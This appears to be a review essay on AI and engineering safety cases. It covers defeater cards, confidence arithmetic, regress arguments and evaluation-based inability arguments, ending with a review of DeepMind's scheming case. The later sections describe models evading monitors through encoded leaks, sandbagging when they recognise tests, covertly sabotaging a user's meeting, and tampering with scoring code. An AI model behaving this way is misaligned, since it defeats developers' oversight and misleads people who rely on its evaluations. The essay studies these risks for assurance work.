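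So there is little reason yet to let this grader decide which doubts an engineer reads. It also predicts only whether a doubt is specific and sounds reasonable. The developers confirmed far fewer doubts than the reviewers found well formed, and they could not use even a perfect grader of this kind to decide which doubts to take seriously.

To show that a grader is reliable, you need trustworthy marks to compare it with, and here the marks came from people who agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. The grader is one more thing that needs assurance, so the regress continues. Proposals such as *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which aims to automate the review of safety cases written in GSN, face the same problem. A better standard than reviewers' marks would be the result of investigating each doubt, particularly whether the investigation found a fault.

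### Doubts that are there for show

An author can also fill a safety case with doubts that are easy to answer. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, warn about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. They complain that several published ones amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard card for each doubt, with a version, a date, a status and answers to six questions. The last column below is an invented card for the doubt about encoded leaks from the coding agent.

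| Question | What the author records | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The claim under attack, the doubt and its source | The monitor may miss more than two in ten encoded leaks; a reviewer noticed this |
| Why? | The reasons, the assumptions and the severity | Staff staged few encoded leaks; the case assumes the monitor copes with every form; high |
| Who? | The expertise of the people involved, and any tools | One security engineer, no tools |
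| When? | The trigger, the frequency and the stage of the system's life | Whenever the agent compresses or encodes a file in daily use |
| Where? | The component and the conditions of use | The monitor, on tasks with access to confidential files |
| How? | The response, the evidence that it works, its limits and the remaining risk | Decode files before the monitor reads them; unusual encodings remain a risk |

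This card is meant to be hard to fill in for a doubt like "Unless it doesn't work". The "who" row is also useful when a language model raised the doubt, because a later reviewer can take the model's known weaknesses into account.

Gohar and colleagues derived 16 criteria for the cards from 46 papers and their own experience. They then wrote cards for a drone and for a program made of DNA molecules, and published twelve more covering seven systems. One assumption in the drone's safety argument was that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. On the card, they explain that badly calibrated sensors can share errors, and that combining the sensors makes these errors worse. This is a much better doubt than "Unless detection fails". But they also write on the card that delays of more than 1.5 seconds violate a two-second limit. A reviewer would want this explained, and a detailed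 form makes such confusion easier to spot, though it doesn't prevent it.

These examples show that the inventors of the cards can use them. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so nobody knows whether engineers with cards find more serious doubts than engineers without them. They also admit that "defeater hacking" remains possible, in which an author leaves out the awkward doubts and writes careful cards for the rest. Apart from the identifying details, a card has 17 fields, so the 105 doubts in the CERN case would need nearly 1,800 entries, which tired authors might well fill in as a formality.

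In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Richard Hawkins (2025), one of the inventors of the separate confidence argument, proposes changing how people work instead of adding a new form or notation. To counter confirmation bias, developers would attack their own argument as they build it. Each time they break a claim into smaller ones, they look for significant challenges. Before going on to the next level, they rebut each challenge, respond to it much as they would to an assurance deficit, or arrange to monitor for the problem. Independent reviewers examine the result, and the developers keep revising it while the system is in use.

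His example is an insulin pump whose list of hazards includes low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. When the developers look for challenges to the list, they learn from experience with earlier pumps that patients can have allergic reactions to the materials, and they add this as a fourth hazard while there is still time to change the design. Changing the design would have been far more expensive if they had left the search for doubts to a final reviewer.

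The timing is the best part of the proposal. The proposal may not cure confirmation bias, because the developers also decide which challenges are significant. In the pump example, they dismiss the possibility that users might modify the pump, partly because they believe there is no credible way to do it. Their tests support this, but a team with the same belief and worse tests could write the same rebuttal. Hawkins relies on independent reviewers to catch such mistakes. The pump is a simplified illustration, and he leaves trials on complete systems and by independent developers to further work.

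### What practitioners report, and what nobody has measured

Engineers who have used these methods at work generally speak well of them. In their CERN study, Viger and colleagues summarise a report by Diemert and Joyce on eliminative arguments for seven industrial systems: four in cars, two in railways and one industrial controller. The arguments had between 14 and 513 nodes. Diemert and Joyce found that the method increased confidence in the safety cases and helped independent assessors, but they presented their lessons informally and did not publish the complete cases. BlackBerry QNX's account of its certification does not compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise.

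Many of these reports come from people with a stake in the method. Critical Systems Labs writes safety cases commercially and makes Socrates, the software its engineers used for the CERN argument. According to Viger, Socrates now has a feature that uses a language model to generate doubts. This stake is a reason to want trials by outsiders, though it doesn't make the results wrong, and the CERN team did publish its argument for others to inspect.

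The lack of evidence extends to safety cases in general. According to Viger and colleagues, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that nobody has systematically evaluated when, how and why the methods bring benefits in practice, and that claims about their value should rest on empirical evidence. Sujan and colleagues, who reviewed six British industries, also called for more research on what safety cases contribute to safety. The CERN study is partly a response to this gap. It shows that the argument cost little compared with the protection system, which cost roughly 200 million dollars, and that it uncovered real doubts, but it doesn't show that the collider is safer as a result.

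Even if safety cases had a large benefit, it would be hard to detect in accident records, because serious accidents are rare and companies that write careful safety cases probably differ from others in many ways. The search for doubts is easier to study. Researchers could plant known mistakes in several safety cases, give the cases to teams with and without a language model or a set of cards, and count the mistakes each team finds. Like staged leaks, planted mistakes are limited to what people can think of, but the trial would at least show which methods miss even those.

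## The arithmetic of confidence and of long chains of checks

After people have searched a safety case for doubts and dealt with those they found, someone still has to decide whether the remaining confidence is enough. Some engineers want to base this decision on a number, so they treat confidence in a claim as an assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true. The assessor calculates this probability from the evidence up to the top claim. The Baconian scores of eliminative argumentation can't serve as inputs to this calculation because they only count removed doubts.

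*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives one example in favor of using numbers and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers worried about how seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby think numbers are most useful where an industry asks for different amounts of assurance at different levels of risk, as the guideline for aircraft software does with its five levels. A number can then help a developer decide where to spend less.

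### When a claim needs all its subclaims

Suppose the company's top claim about its coding agent is true only if five subclaims are true: the agent rarely leaks, the monitor catches nearly all leaks, the transcripts are complete, the company deploys the version it tested, and engineers give the agent only the kinds of tasks covered by the tests. If an assessor is 0.95 confident in each subclaim, how confident should the assessor be that all five are true?

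The probability that all five subclaims are true depends on how the doubts about them overlap. Each subclaim has a 0.05 chance of being false. If no two can be false together, the doubts add up to 0.25, which leaves a probability of 0.75. If the subclaims are independent, the probability is 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. If the only thing that could make any of them false is a single mistake that would make all five false, the total doubt is 0.05 and the probability is 0.95.

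The two extremes are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n subclaims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n are true) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The bounds hold however the subclaims are related, so an assessor can use the lower one without knowing the relationship. For five subclaims at 0.95, the lower bound is 0.75, only slightly below the 0.774 for independent subclaims. The main difficulty is the number of subclaims, because with a hundred at 0.95 the lower bound is zero and the figure for independent subclaims is 0.006. To guarantee 0.95 overall, the assessor would need 0.9995 for each of the hundred. The engineers' argument for the CERN collider had 506 nodes.

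If a claim needs all its subclaims to hold, a shared cause of failure raises the probability that the claim holds, because failures that coincide leave fewer cases in which any subclaim fails. The effect is the opposite when either of two safeguards would be enough, as with two monitors watching the same agent. If each monitor misses 5 per cent of leaks, 0.25 per cent of leaks get past both when their misses are independent, but up to 5 per cent could get past both if they share a blind spot.

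### Choosing a formula for each step

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the lower bound, which they call the sum of doubts, or, for independent subclaims, the product. They no longer recommend either for general use, because both give low figures for any large case, regardless of its argument. Dividing a bold step into several careful ones usually lowers the figure.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's new method, the assessor estimates how much a claim's subclaims reduce the doubt about it, and chooses a formula according to how the subclaims combine to support the claim. The calculation comes last, after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with its defeaters.

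In one example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run. Tests give 95 per cent confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90 per cent. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5 per cent of 10 per cent, so confidence is 99.5 per cent. The assessor then multiplies this by the confidence in a side claim that the methods are different enough. If confidence in the side claim is 90 per cent, the result is about 89.5 per cent.

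This last step seems wrong. The assessor had 95 per cent confidence from the tests alone, and adding favourable evidence has lowered it. Multiplying by 90 per cent treats the case as worthless if the methods are alike, but the tests would still support the claim. Allowing for that gives at least 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 per cent.

Other formulas suit other arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several of them to the same three subclaims, with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

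| How the subclaims support the claim | Formula | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim needs all three, and nobody knows how the doubts overlap | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| The claim needs all three, and they are independent | Product | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the success of the one before | Product of conditional probabilities (0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95) | 0.761 |
| Each covers its own share of the risk (50, 30 and 20 per cent) | Weighted average | 0.865 |
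| The strongest removes every doubt that the others remove | Largest of the three | 0.90 |
| Each removes doubts about the whole claim independently | One minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45 per cent down to 0.3 per cent. Whether 0.85 should have been 0.87 matters far less than the choice of row. That choice is itself a claim about how the evidence fits together, and it needs its own support.

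Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a weighted average divides the risk into a first hazard alone (60 per cent), a second alone (30 per cent) and everything else (10 per cent). Confidence in the three parts is 90, 95 and 80 per cent respectively, so the average is 90.5 per cent. This is a sensible figure for how likely the system is to cope with one situation drawn from the three groups. But the claim that the system can cope with all three can't be more probable than its weakest part, which is at 80 per cent.

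### The NASA counterexamples

The strongest criticism of such calculations is in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA report that examined twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian belief networks, diagrams in which an analyst specifies how the probability of each variable depends on others. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related method, in which an analyst can separately record belief for a claim, belief against it and ignorance. The last used weighted averages.

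For each of twelve techniques, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce a published example and then alter it until the answer became absurd. They succeeded with nine. Two of the others had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example didn't suit the exercise.

Under six techniques, good evidence can hide bad evidence. One argument covering 21 hazards scored a sufficiency of 0.801 for the claim that the developers had dealt with all of them. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence on one hazard with strong evidence to the contrary, the figure fell only to 0.765, and the argument would still have been acceptable under that technique.

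Three techniques gave different answers when only the description of the hazards changed. In the same argument, Graydon and Holloway combined 19 of the well-handled hazards into one. The system and the evidence about it stayed the same, but the figure fell from 0.765 to 0.079.

They also found faults specific to individual techniques. In one, confidence that a system was safe barely depended on whether its list of hazards was complete. An analyst who was 99.9 per cent sure the list was complete would have 90 per cent confidence in the system's safety, and one who was 0.1 per cent sure would still have 86 per cent. Another technique could give the highest score to a hazard log written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, because its questions covered only whether information about their competence existed.

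The new method does handle the problem of the hazard list, because the assessor multiplies by confidence that the list is complete. Confidence in safety would then fall from about 90 per cent to 0.09 per cent, as it should.

Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about hidden bad evidence is that reviewers judge soundness before anyone calculates confidence, and they would never have judged such an argument sound. This is a fair defence of the whole procedure, but Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their formulas, like most others, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. If 19 equally weighted subclaims have a confidence of 0.95 and one has 0.60, the average is still 0.93. Reviewers might well have accepted the weak one as probably true. The method would expose it only if somebody looked at the twenty separate figures as well as the average.

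The problem with describing hazards differently also affects a plain average. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but if an author splits the stronger one into ten parts at 95 per cent each, the average rises to 90.9. Bloomfield and Rushby call this split contrived, because a good argument divides naturally and smaller parts would usually have less evidence behind them. Their weighted formula handles the split better, because the result stays at 72.5 if the ten parts share the original subclaim's half of the weight. But someone has to justify the weights, and Graydon and Holloway found that earlier proposals gave no guidance on this beyond examples with equal weights.

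So the new method avoids the worst results, largely because people have already made the difficult judgements. That doesn't show whether its figures are trustworthy in practice, and Graydon and Holloway found little evidence on whether those of any earlier technique are. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed arguments on a five-point scale, and the technique's answers differed from theirs by roughly one point. The students also differed from their own earlier answers by almost as much. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they had no data on its accuracy.

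Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests. Different analysts should get similar confidence figures for the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar figures, and systems with higher figures should have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and invented examples, and report no such tests.

### How much a result should change anyone's mind

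All these calculations start with confidence in individual claims given the evidence. A high figure there can be misleading, because the assessor may have been confident before seeing any evidence. A confirmation measure isolates what the evidence contributed. The one Bloomfield and Rushby use here comes from the statistician I. J. Good:

log [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)]

E is the evidence and C is the claim. Like the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, Good's measure is zero when the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

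Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a program that passes its tests. In their invented example, a correct program has a 98.5 per cent chance of passing and an incorrect one has a 33.1 per cent chance, so a pass is only about three times as likely if the program is correct. Passing raises the probability that the program is correct from 98.5 per cent to only 99.5 per cent. If the program fails, it is still 59 per cent likely to be correct.

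The problem is that the test oracle often gives the wrong verdict. Bloomfield and Rushby add a requirement that engineers first judge the specification to be easy to test. An incorrect program then has a 13.3 per cent chance of passing, and a correct program is over seven times as likely to pass as an incorrect one. Their final figure rises only from 99.5 to 99.85 per cent, so someone who looked at that alone could miss how much the tests had improved.

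A confirmation measure also limits what the coding agent's 300 clean tasks can show. Compare an agent that never leaks with one that leaks in one task in a hundred. The leaky agent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 tasks without a leak, so a clean result is about 20 times likelier from the agent that never leaks. Now suppose the leaky agent has a one in ten chance of recognising the tests and behaving perfectly throughout. Its chance of a clean result rises to 14 per cent, and the ratio falls to about seven. The ratio can never exceed ten, however many tasks the company runs, because the leaky agent always has at least a one in ten chance of a clean result. If the chance of recognition were one in two, the limit would be two.

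### What testing cannot show, and what a prior belief adds

Even if a system could not recognise tests, establishing very low failure rates by testing would take too long. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in N trials, engineers need about 3N consecutive failure-free trials, so 300 clean tasks support a claim of fewer than one leak in a hundred. The illustrative frontier AI case of Buhl and colleagues aims for a yearly probability of catastrophe below one in ten million. Demonstrating this by operation alone would take some 30 million years without a catastrophe. A million copies of the system could accumulate those years in three decades, if the world they operated in didn't change.

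A clean record is also weaker evidence about the future than people tend to expect. Suppose an assessor initially regards every leak rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 300 clean tasks, Bayes' theorem gives only an even chance that the next 300 will all be clean, and a 9 per cent chance that the next 3,000 will be.

To do better, the assessor needs some reason to expect no failures at all. For ordinary software, a mathematical proof or a good development process can make it likely that a program has no faults of the relevant kind. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that belief with the test results. The assessor states only a probability q that the system has no faults. For everything else, the calculation uses whichever failure rate makes the prediction worst. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo's work on such worst-case predictions of long-term reliability.

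If a faulty system fails with probability p on each task, then after n clean tasks the chance that the next m are also clean is:

[q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The assessor takes the value of p that makes this smallest. A very high p is no longer credible after n clean tasks, and a very low p would do little harm in the next m, so the worst value is somewhere in between. For the coding agent after 300 clean tasks:

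| Belief before testing | Chance that the next 300 tasks are clean | Chance that the next 3,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Every leak rate is equally likely | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| At least 50 per cent that the agent never leaks | At least 0.83 | At least 0.60 |
| At least 90 per cent that the agent never leaks | At least 0.97 | At least 0.93 |

The prior belief makes a very large difference, especially over the longer period, because a system without faults can run indefinitely without failing, while one with even a small failure rate will eventually fail.

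But the calculation is conservative only about what the assessor leaves open. It takes the 90 per cent as given and assumes that the tests resemble real work. The 90 per cent has to come from evidence about how the developer built the system, because the tests can't supply it. Aircraft software engineers can point to decades of experience with a guideline, but it is hard to say what would justify 90 per cent confidence that a trained agent will never leak. If a company assumed 90 per cent anyway, its reassuring result would come mostly from that assumption.

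### Following the chain forever

A reviewer can ask for the probability that an assessor's figures are right, then for the probability that the answer to that question is right, and so on without end. The philosophers David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg have shown that an endless series of uncertain checks usually doesn't reduce confidence to nothing.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg trace this question to a dispute that lasted more than twenty years between C. I. Lewis, who held that any statement of probability presupposes something certain, and Hans Reichenbach, who disagreed. Atkinson and Peijnenburg defended endless chains of probabilistic reasons against two objections in *Probabilistic Justification and the Regress Problem* (2008), and collected their results in an open-access book, *Fading Foundations* (2017).

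The argument needs only elementary probability. The company's script counts leaks, a trial with planted leaks checks the script, a review checks the trial, and so on. Let P₀ be the probability that the script's count is right, P₁ the probability that the trial is sound, P₂ the probability that the review is sound, and so on. Suppose every check is right with probability a when the next check is sound, and with probability b when it isn't. Then:

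P₀ = aP₁ + b(1 − P₁) = b + (a − b)P₁

P₁ depends on P₂ in the same way, so we can substitute repeatedly. After n levels:

P₀ = b[1 + (a − b) + … + (a − b)ⁿ⁻¹] + (a − b)ⁿPₙ

The remote end of the chain, Pₙ, now counts only to the extent of (a − b)ⁿ. As long as a − b is less than 1, this weight shrinks towards zero as the chain grows, and P₀ settles at:

b / (1 − a + b)

Here are two chains worked out:

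| | a = 0.95, b = 0.60 | a = 0.99, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Value for an endless chain | 0.923 | 0.5 |
| Weight of the remote end after three levels | 0.043 | 0.94 |
| Weight of the remote end after ten levels | 0.00003 | 0.82 |
| P₀ after three levels if the remote end is certainly unsound | 0.884 | 0.03 |
| P₀ after three levels if the remote end is certainly sound | 0.926 | 0.97 |

In the chain with a = 0.95 and b = 0.60, each check has some merit of its own. For example, the script would find many leaks even if its trial had been badly designed. After three levels, someone who thinks the remaining checks are worthless and someone who thinks they are perfect differ by only 0.043 in their confidence in the count. The company has a good reason to stop there, because further questions would hardly change the answer.

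In the other chain, each check is better when the next one is sound, at 99 per cent reliable, but almost useless when it is not. Electronic signatures might work like this if each can be trusted only when another confirms it. The far end of the chain still has most of its weight after ten levels, and it takes about 150 levels to reduce this to 5 per cent. If the chain never ends, the count has a 50 per cent chance of being right.

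An endless chain can have a high value even when the checks depend heavily on each other, provided b is not too small compared with 1 − a. In a review of *Fading Foundations*, William Roche works through chains with a = 0.99 and b = 0.04, for which the limit is 0.8. With three propositions in the chain, changing the last one's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the first one's from 0.890 to 0.168. With a hundred propositions, the same change reduces it only from 0.801 to 0.796.

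If a is 1 and b is 0, each check is right exactly when the next one is. The weight then stays at 1 however long the chain is, and the formula for the limit becomes zero divided by zero. Similarly, Dung's theory leaves an endless chain of challenges undecided because every attack counts in full. Atkinson and Peijnenburg find that the great majority of regresses are harmless and that the remote end keeps its influence only in exceptional cases.

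According to Roche, they extend the result to networks that branch in many directions and show that a series of probabilities about probabilities has the same mathematical form. They also answer the objection that finite minds can't handle infinite chains. A short chain often gets close enough to the limit, so nobody needs to complete an infinite one.

### Where a and b come from

Atkinson and Peijnenburg raise the objection that a and b need support too. A liar could invent a chain with excellent values for both, and the formula would give an excellent result. They reply that in real reasoning, unlike in fiction, the conditional probabilities "arise from observation and experiment". They accept that this won't satisfy a determined sceptic, and they assume that there is a real world and that facts about it can justify probabilities.

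Roche concludes that they have explained how to get more justification from justification one already has, but not how to get any in the first place. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* makes the related point that support from infinitely many conditional probabilities is consistent with foundationalism, the view that justification has to begin somewhere. On that reading, the conditional probabilities that link the chain serve as the foundation, rather than something at the end of it.

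The move is still useful for a safety case because the company can study how often the script would be right if the trial of it were flawed, while it is hard to investigate what ultimately supports the whole argument. The company could run the script on leaks planted by people who had never seen the agent's work, or compare the script's counts with those of engineers who read the transcripts. Either exercise would give the company some information about b, although it couldn't do this for every level, and a reviewer could question each exercise.

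The company should be most careful about checks with a common cause of failure. If the people who wrote the script also designed the trial, one misunderstanding could spoil both. When the trial is unsound, the script is also more likely to be wrong, so b is lower than an exercise with outsiders would suggest. Suppose the company has estimated b at 0.60, but it is really 0.10. The endless chain then settles at 0.667 instead of 0.923, and the remote end has a weight of 0.61 after three levels instead of 0.043, so the company would have stopped asking questions far too early.

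A long chain also cannot make up for mediocre checks. When a is greater than b, the limit lies between them, so confidence of 0.999 requires a to be above 0.999. Convergence gives the company a reason to stop asking about further checks, but the limit may be too low for the company's decision.

### Numbers for a frontier AI case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the older Assurance 2.0 arithmetic to a published argument about cyberattacks. It separates the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for that claim, and compares this to a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny and adds that such forecasts are right 95 per cent of the time.

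The paper examines the part of the argument about new kinds of attack that nobody can test for in advance. The claim is that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. To do this, the developer must detect the attack within a day, update the safety case within five days, and shut the model down within one more day. For illustration, the paper assumes probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for these steps, given the evidence, and adds figures for the four side claims.

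The sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero, and the product gives about 0.2. To reach 0.95 for this small part of the case, each of the seven inputs would need to be about 0.993 under either method. The paper doubts that anyone could achieve this for claims about future behaviour, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model.

The paper wrongly says that the lower bound assumes independent claims; it holds however much the doubts overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby later revisited the example and concluded that the product is exactly right here, because each step is conditional on the success of the one before. A better formula therefore wouldn't improve the result. The inputs were invented, so the 0.2 doesn't estimate how safe any real model is, but the required 0.993 doesn't depend on them.

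The paper also tries to make the inputs less subjective by simulating a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played experts in 40 roles for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, this panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities matched the frequency of events more closely. The panel then assessed eight published doubts about the cyberattack case. It gave a 67 per cent probability to the doubt that developers have an incentive not to shut models down, and 19 per cent to the doubt that models might scheme to get around the training meant to reveal their abilities.

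Repeating the procedure ten times changed the estimates by only a few percentage points. The paper treats this consistency as a strength, although Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that a technique that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent, which may mean only that the model gives most well-phrased doubts a fairly high probability. Fifty copies of one model also share its blind spots, whatever roles they are given. The model's results on questions about public events provide little evidence of how well it assesses doubts about a safety case, since nobody yet knows which of those doubts are correct.

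Even a convincing figure of 0.95 would not be enough for the most serious risks. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula, from International Atomic Energy Agency guidance, for the overall risk R when the argument itself might be wrong:

R = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose a developer argues that its model has a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, but the chance is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. With 95 per cent confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about one in 20,000, or about 500 times the claimed figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The total could fall to one in ten million only if the developer were certain of the argument. Reaching even two in ten million would require about 99.99 per cent confidence. If another safeguard reduced the risk under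 a mistaken argument to one in 100,000, about 99 per cent confidence would be enough to reach two in ten million.

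## AI safety cases that rest on evaluations

AI developers cannot point to decades of safe operation, so their safety cases rely heavily on evaluations. Developers usually argue that the model is unable to do the dangerous thing. This inability argument is attractive because it avoids the harder question of what the model would do if it could. The coding agent's 300 tasks tested whether it tends to leak. The company could instead order the agent to smuggle a confidential file past the monitor. If the agent tried its hardest and failed all 50 times, the company would have less reason to worry that it might try on its own.

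### From "it failed" to "it cannot"

Fifty failures show inability only under five conditions. Developers have a check for each, and every check assumes something further.

An evaluation task must represent the real danger. A model that fails to smuggle out one file in an afternoon may still be able to leak a database a few lines at a time over a month. Developers choose tasks by threat modelling, which means working out how a model could cause serious harm and testing for the abilities it would need. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven phases and asked experts what each phase would have cost the attackers. This method assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones, and there is very little history of sabotage by a misaligned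 AI to study.

Testers must also help the model do its best, which is called elicitation, because a model may fail with one prompt or set of tools and succeed with another. When METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model and instructions for setting up the software it uses to work on code. Anyone who relies on the results of such tests assumes that nobody will later find a much better set-up. If somebody does, the model's measured ability will rise even though the model hasn't changed.

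The model must not sandbag, or behave differently because it has recognised a test. Evaluators check for this by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and they assume that any decision to hold back would appear there. METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training its models against their chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

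An evaluation can support a safety case only if its scoring is right. To check the scoring, evaluators audit the tasks and read the model's attempts, sometimes with help from other models. They assume that they and these models can tell a real failure from a faulty test.

Finally, the result must carry over to deployment. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the level of ability it considers dangerous, to warn it if a model might reach that level before the next assessment. This assumes that ability won't jump past the margin between assessments. The tested version of a model may also differ from the deployed one. Outside testers examined a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind relied on its own capability evaluations to show that the final version was not materially different, so applying the outside results to the final version depended on further evaluations.

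Many of the things that can go wrong in an evaluation make a capable model look harmless, including poor prompts, sandbagging, and scoring scripts that reject correct work. Someone arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability therefore has to be more suspicious of its failures than of its successes, which is the opposite of how people usually treat test results.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

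A model schemes if it covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The argument's top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".

One branch of the argument holds that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or human decisions. It would need basic situational awareness, which means knowing enough about itself and its surroundings to exploit them. It would also need to be as good at evading oversight as the most skilled humans, which Phuong and colleagues call stealth. Code review and security monitoring usually prevent employees from seriously sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would have to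 be exceptionally stealthy.

The claim in the other branch is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, and it rests on 16 evaluations. Five of them test stealth. The model gets an ordinary task and an illicit side task that it must complete without getting caught, and it passes if it outperforms the top half of a human comparison group. In one evaluation, the model works as a personal assistant and has to make the user miss an important meeting. It must read a reminder email, reply to it, delete it and then remove the evidence from a log. Models read the email and sometimes deleted it, but almost never did the rest. Humans always completed the first three steps and often the fourth. The most capable models passed two of the five evaluations. They had some success at nudging a person towards the wrong hiring decision and at simple tasks such as embedding a numeric code in an email.

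The other 11 evaluations test situational awareness. The model runs into an obstacle, such as a limit on the length of its output, and has to realise without being told that it could remove the obstacle by changing its own settings. The most capable models passed two of the 11, and six were never solved by any model. The models often did not notice the limit, or noticed it and changed nothing.

If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. Sandbagging would be a common-cause failure of the two sets of tests, because a model that was deliberately underperforming would fail both, so they are not two independent layers of protection.

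Phuong and colleagues admitted this doubt and several others. The model could also have failed the tasks because of poor elicitation or because it recognized that it was being tested. The tasks might be too hard or too specific to predict sabotage of real code or research, and the human comparisons were few and noisy. The analogy with employees might not hold, because a model may act faster than a person, have more opportunities to do harm, or have some superhuman skill that its reviewers can't follow. Companies might also oversee models less closely than staff to save money. Phuong and colleagues still expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the following four months.

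### What an outside review found

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers had each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They followed Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Bloomfield, helped to invent. They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and its possible defeaters.

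They list 20 defeaters and mark ten as already noted by Google DeepMind, so a team with no special access doubled the number identified. If new doubts from new reviewers are a sign that a safety case is unfinished, this one was some way from complete.

They used the reasoning behind confirmation measures to weigh the evaluations, but gave their answers in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective.

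| Claim | Support from the evaluations |
|---|---|
| The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| The model does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that these tasks measure | Moderate |
| The model lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

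Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests require the model to realise that it must modify a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues count about three distinct tests. A model that understood its situation well could still fail these tests because it lacked persistence or skill with tools. Most of the tests also cover a single session, whereas a deployed model may learn about its surroundings over weeks.

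Two of the stealth tests, the missed meeting and slipping prohibited content past a monitoring system, support the claim of inability well. The hiring test counts slightly against the claim, because models swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

The deployment claims are weakly supported largely because a model differs from the system around it. Barrett and colleagues drew up a plausible internal deployment with 11 components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and human reviewers, but the evaluations test only the language model. The other components could supply what the model lacks. A prompt might contain facts that a model with poor situational awareness would never have worked out, and a long series of innocent-looking actions might need little stealth at any one step.

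They also dispute the claim that severe harm needs exceptional stealth. Two companies caused such harm without anyone there hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over 460 million dollars.

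The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but Knight Capital's loss is below the billion-dollar threshold that the reviewers chose for severe harm. Both examples still undermine the comparison with employees, because they show that ordinary oversight can let a bad change through, and a misaligned model might need only one. Both were accidents, and Phuong and colleagues could reply that their argument concerns scheming, but their top claim isn't limited to scheming.

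Besides the list of defeaters, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The first concerns the evaluations. In the second, they argue that the case never specifies the human oversight it relies on, and that people checking large volumes of AI output may become tired or too trusting. In the third, they argue that testing a finished model is not enough without assurance about the organisation, for example that it controls which version goes into use and protects the evaluation software from tampering.

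The evaluation software is a particular worry because Google DeepMind uses AI to help write and review code. A misaligned model could loosen a scoring threshold, and the company would then use the altered test on the model's successor. Barrett and colleagues write that "evaluating the evaluators creates an infinite regress problem". In this case, people could partly remedy the regress by writing and controlling the scoring code without help from the model under test.

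The complaint about sandbagging is harder to answer. The reviewers say that Google DeepMind offers no proof that the model didn't sandbag. Proof is too much to ask of any test, but the case also contains no argument against sandbagging and no countermeasure. It would be circular to argue that a model with little situational awareness wouldn't know when to sandbag, because the tests are supposed to establish that it has little situational awareness.

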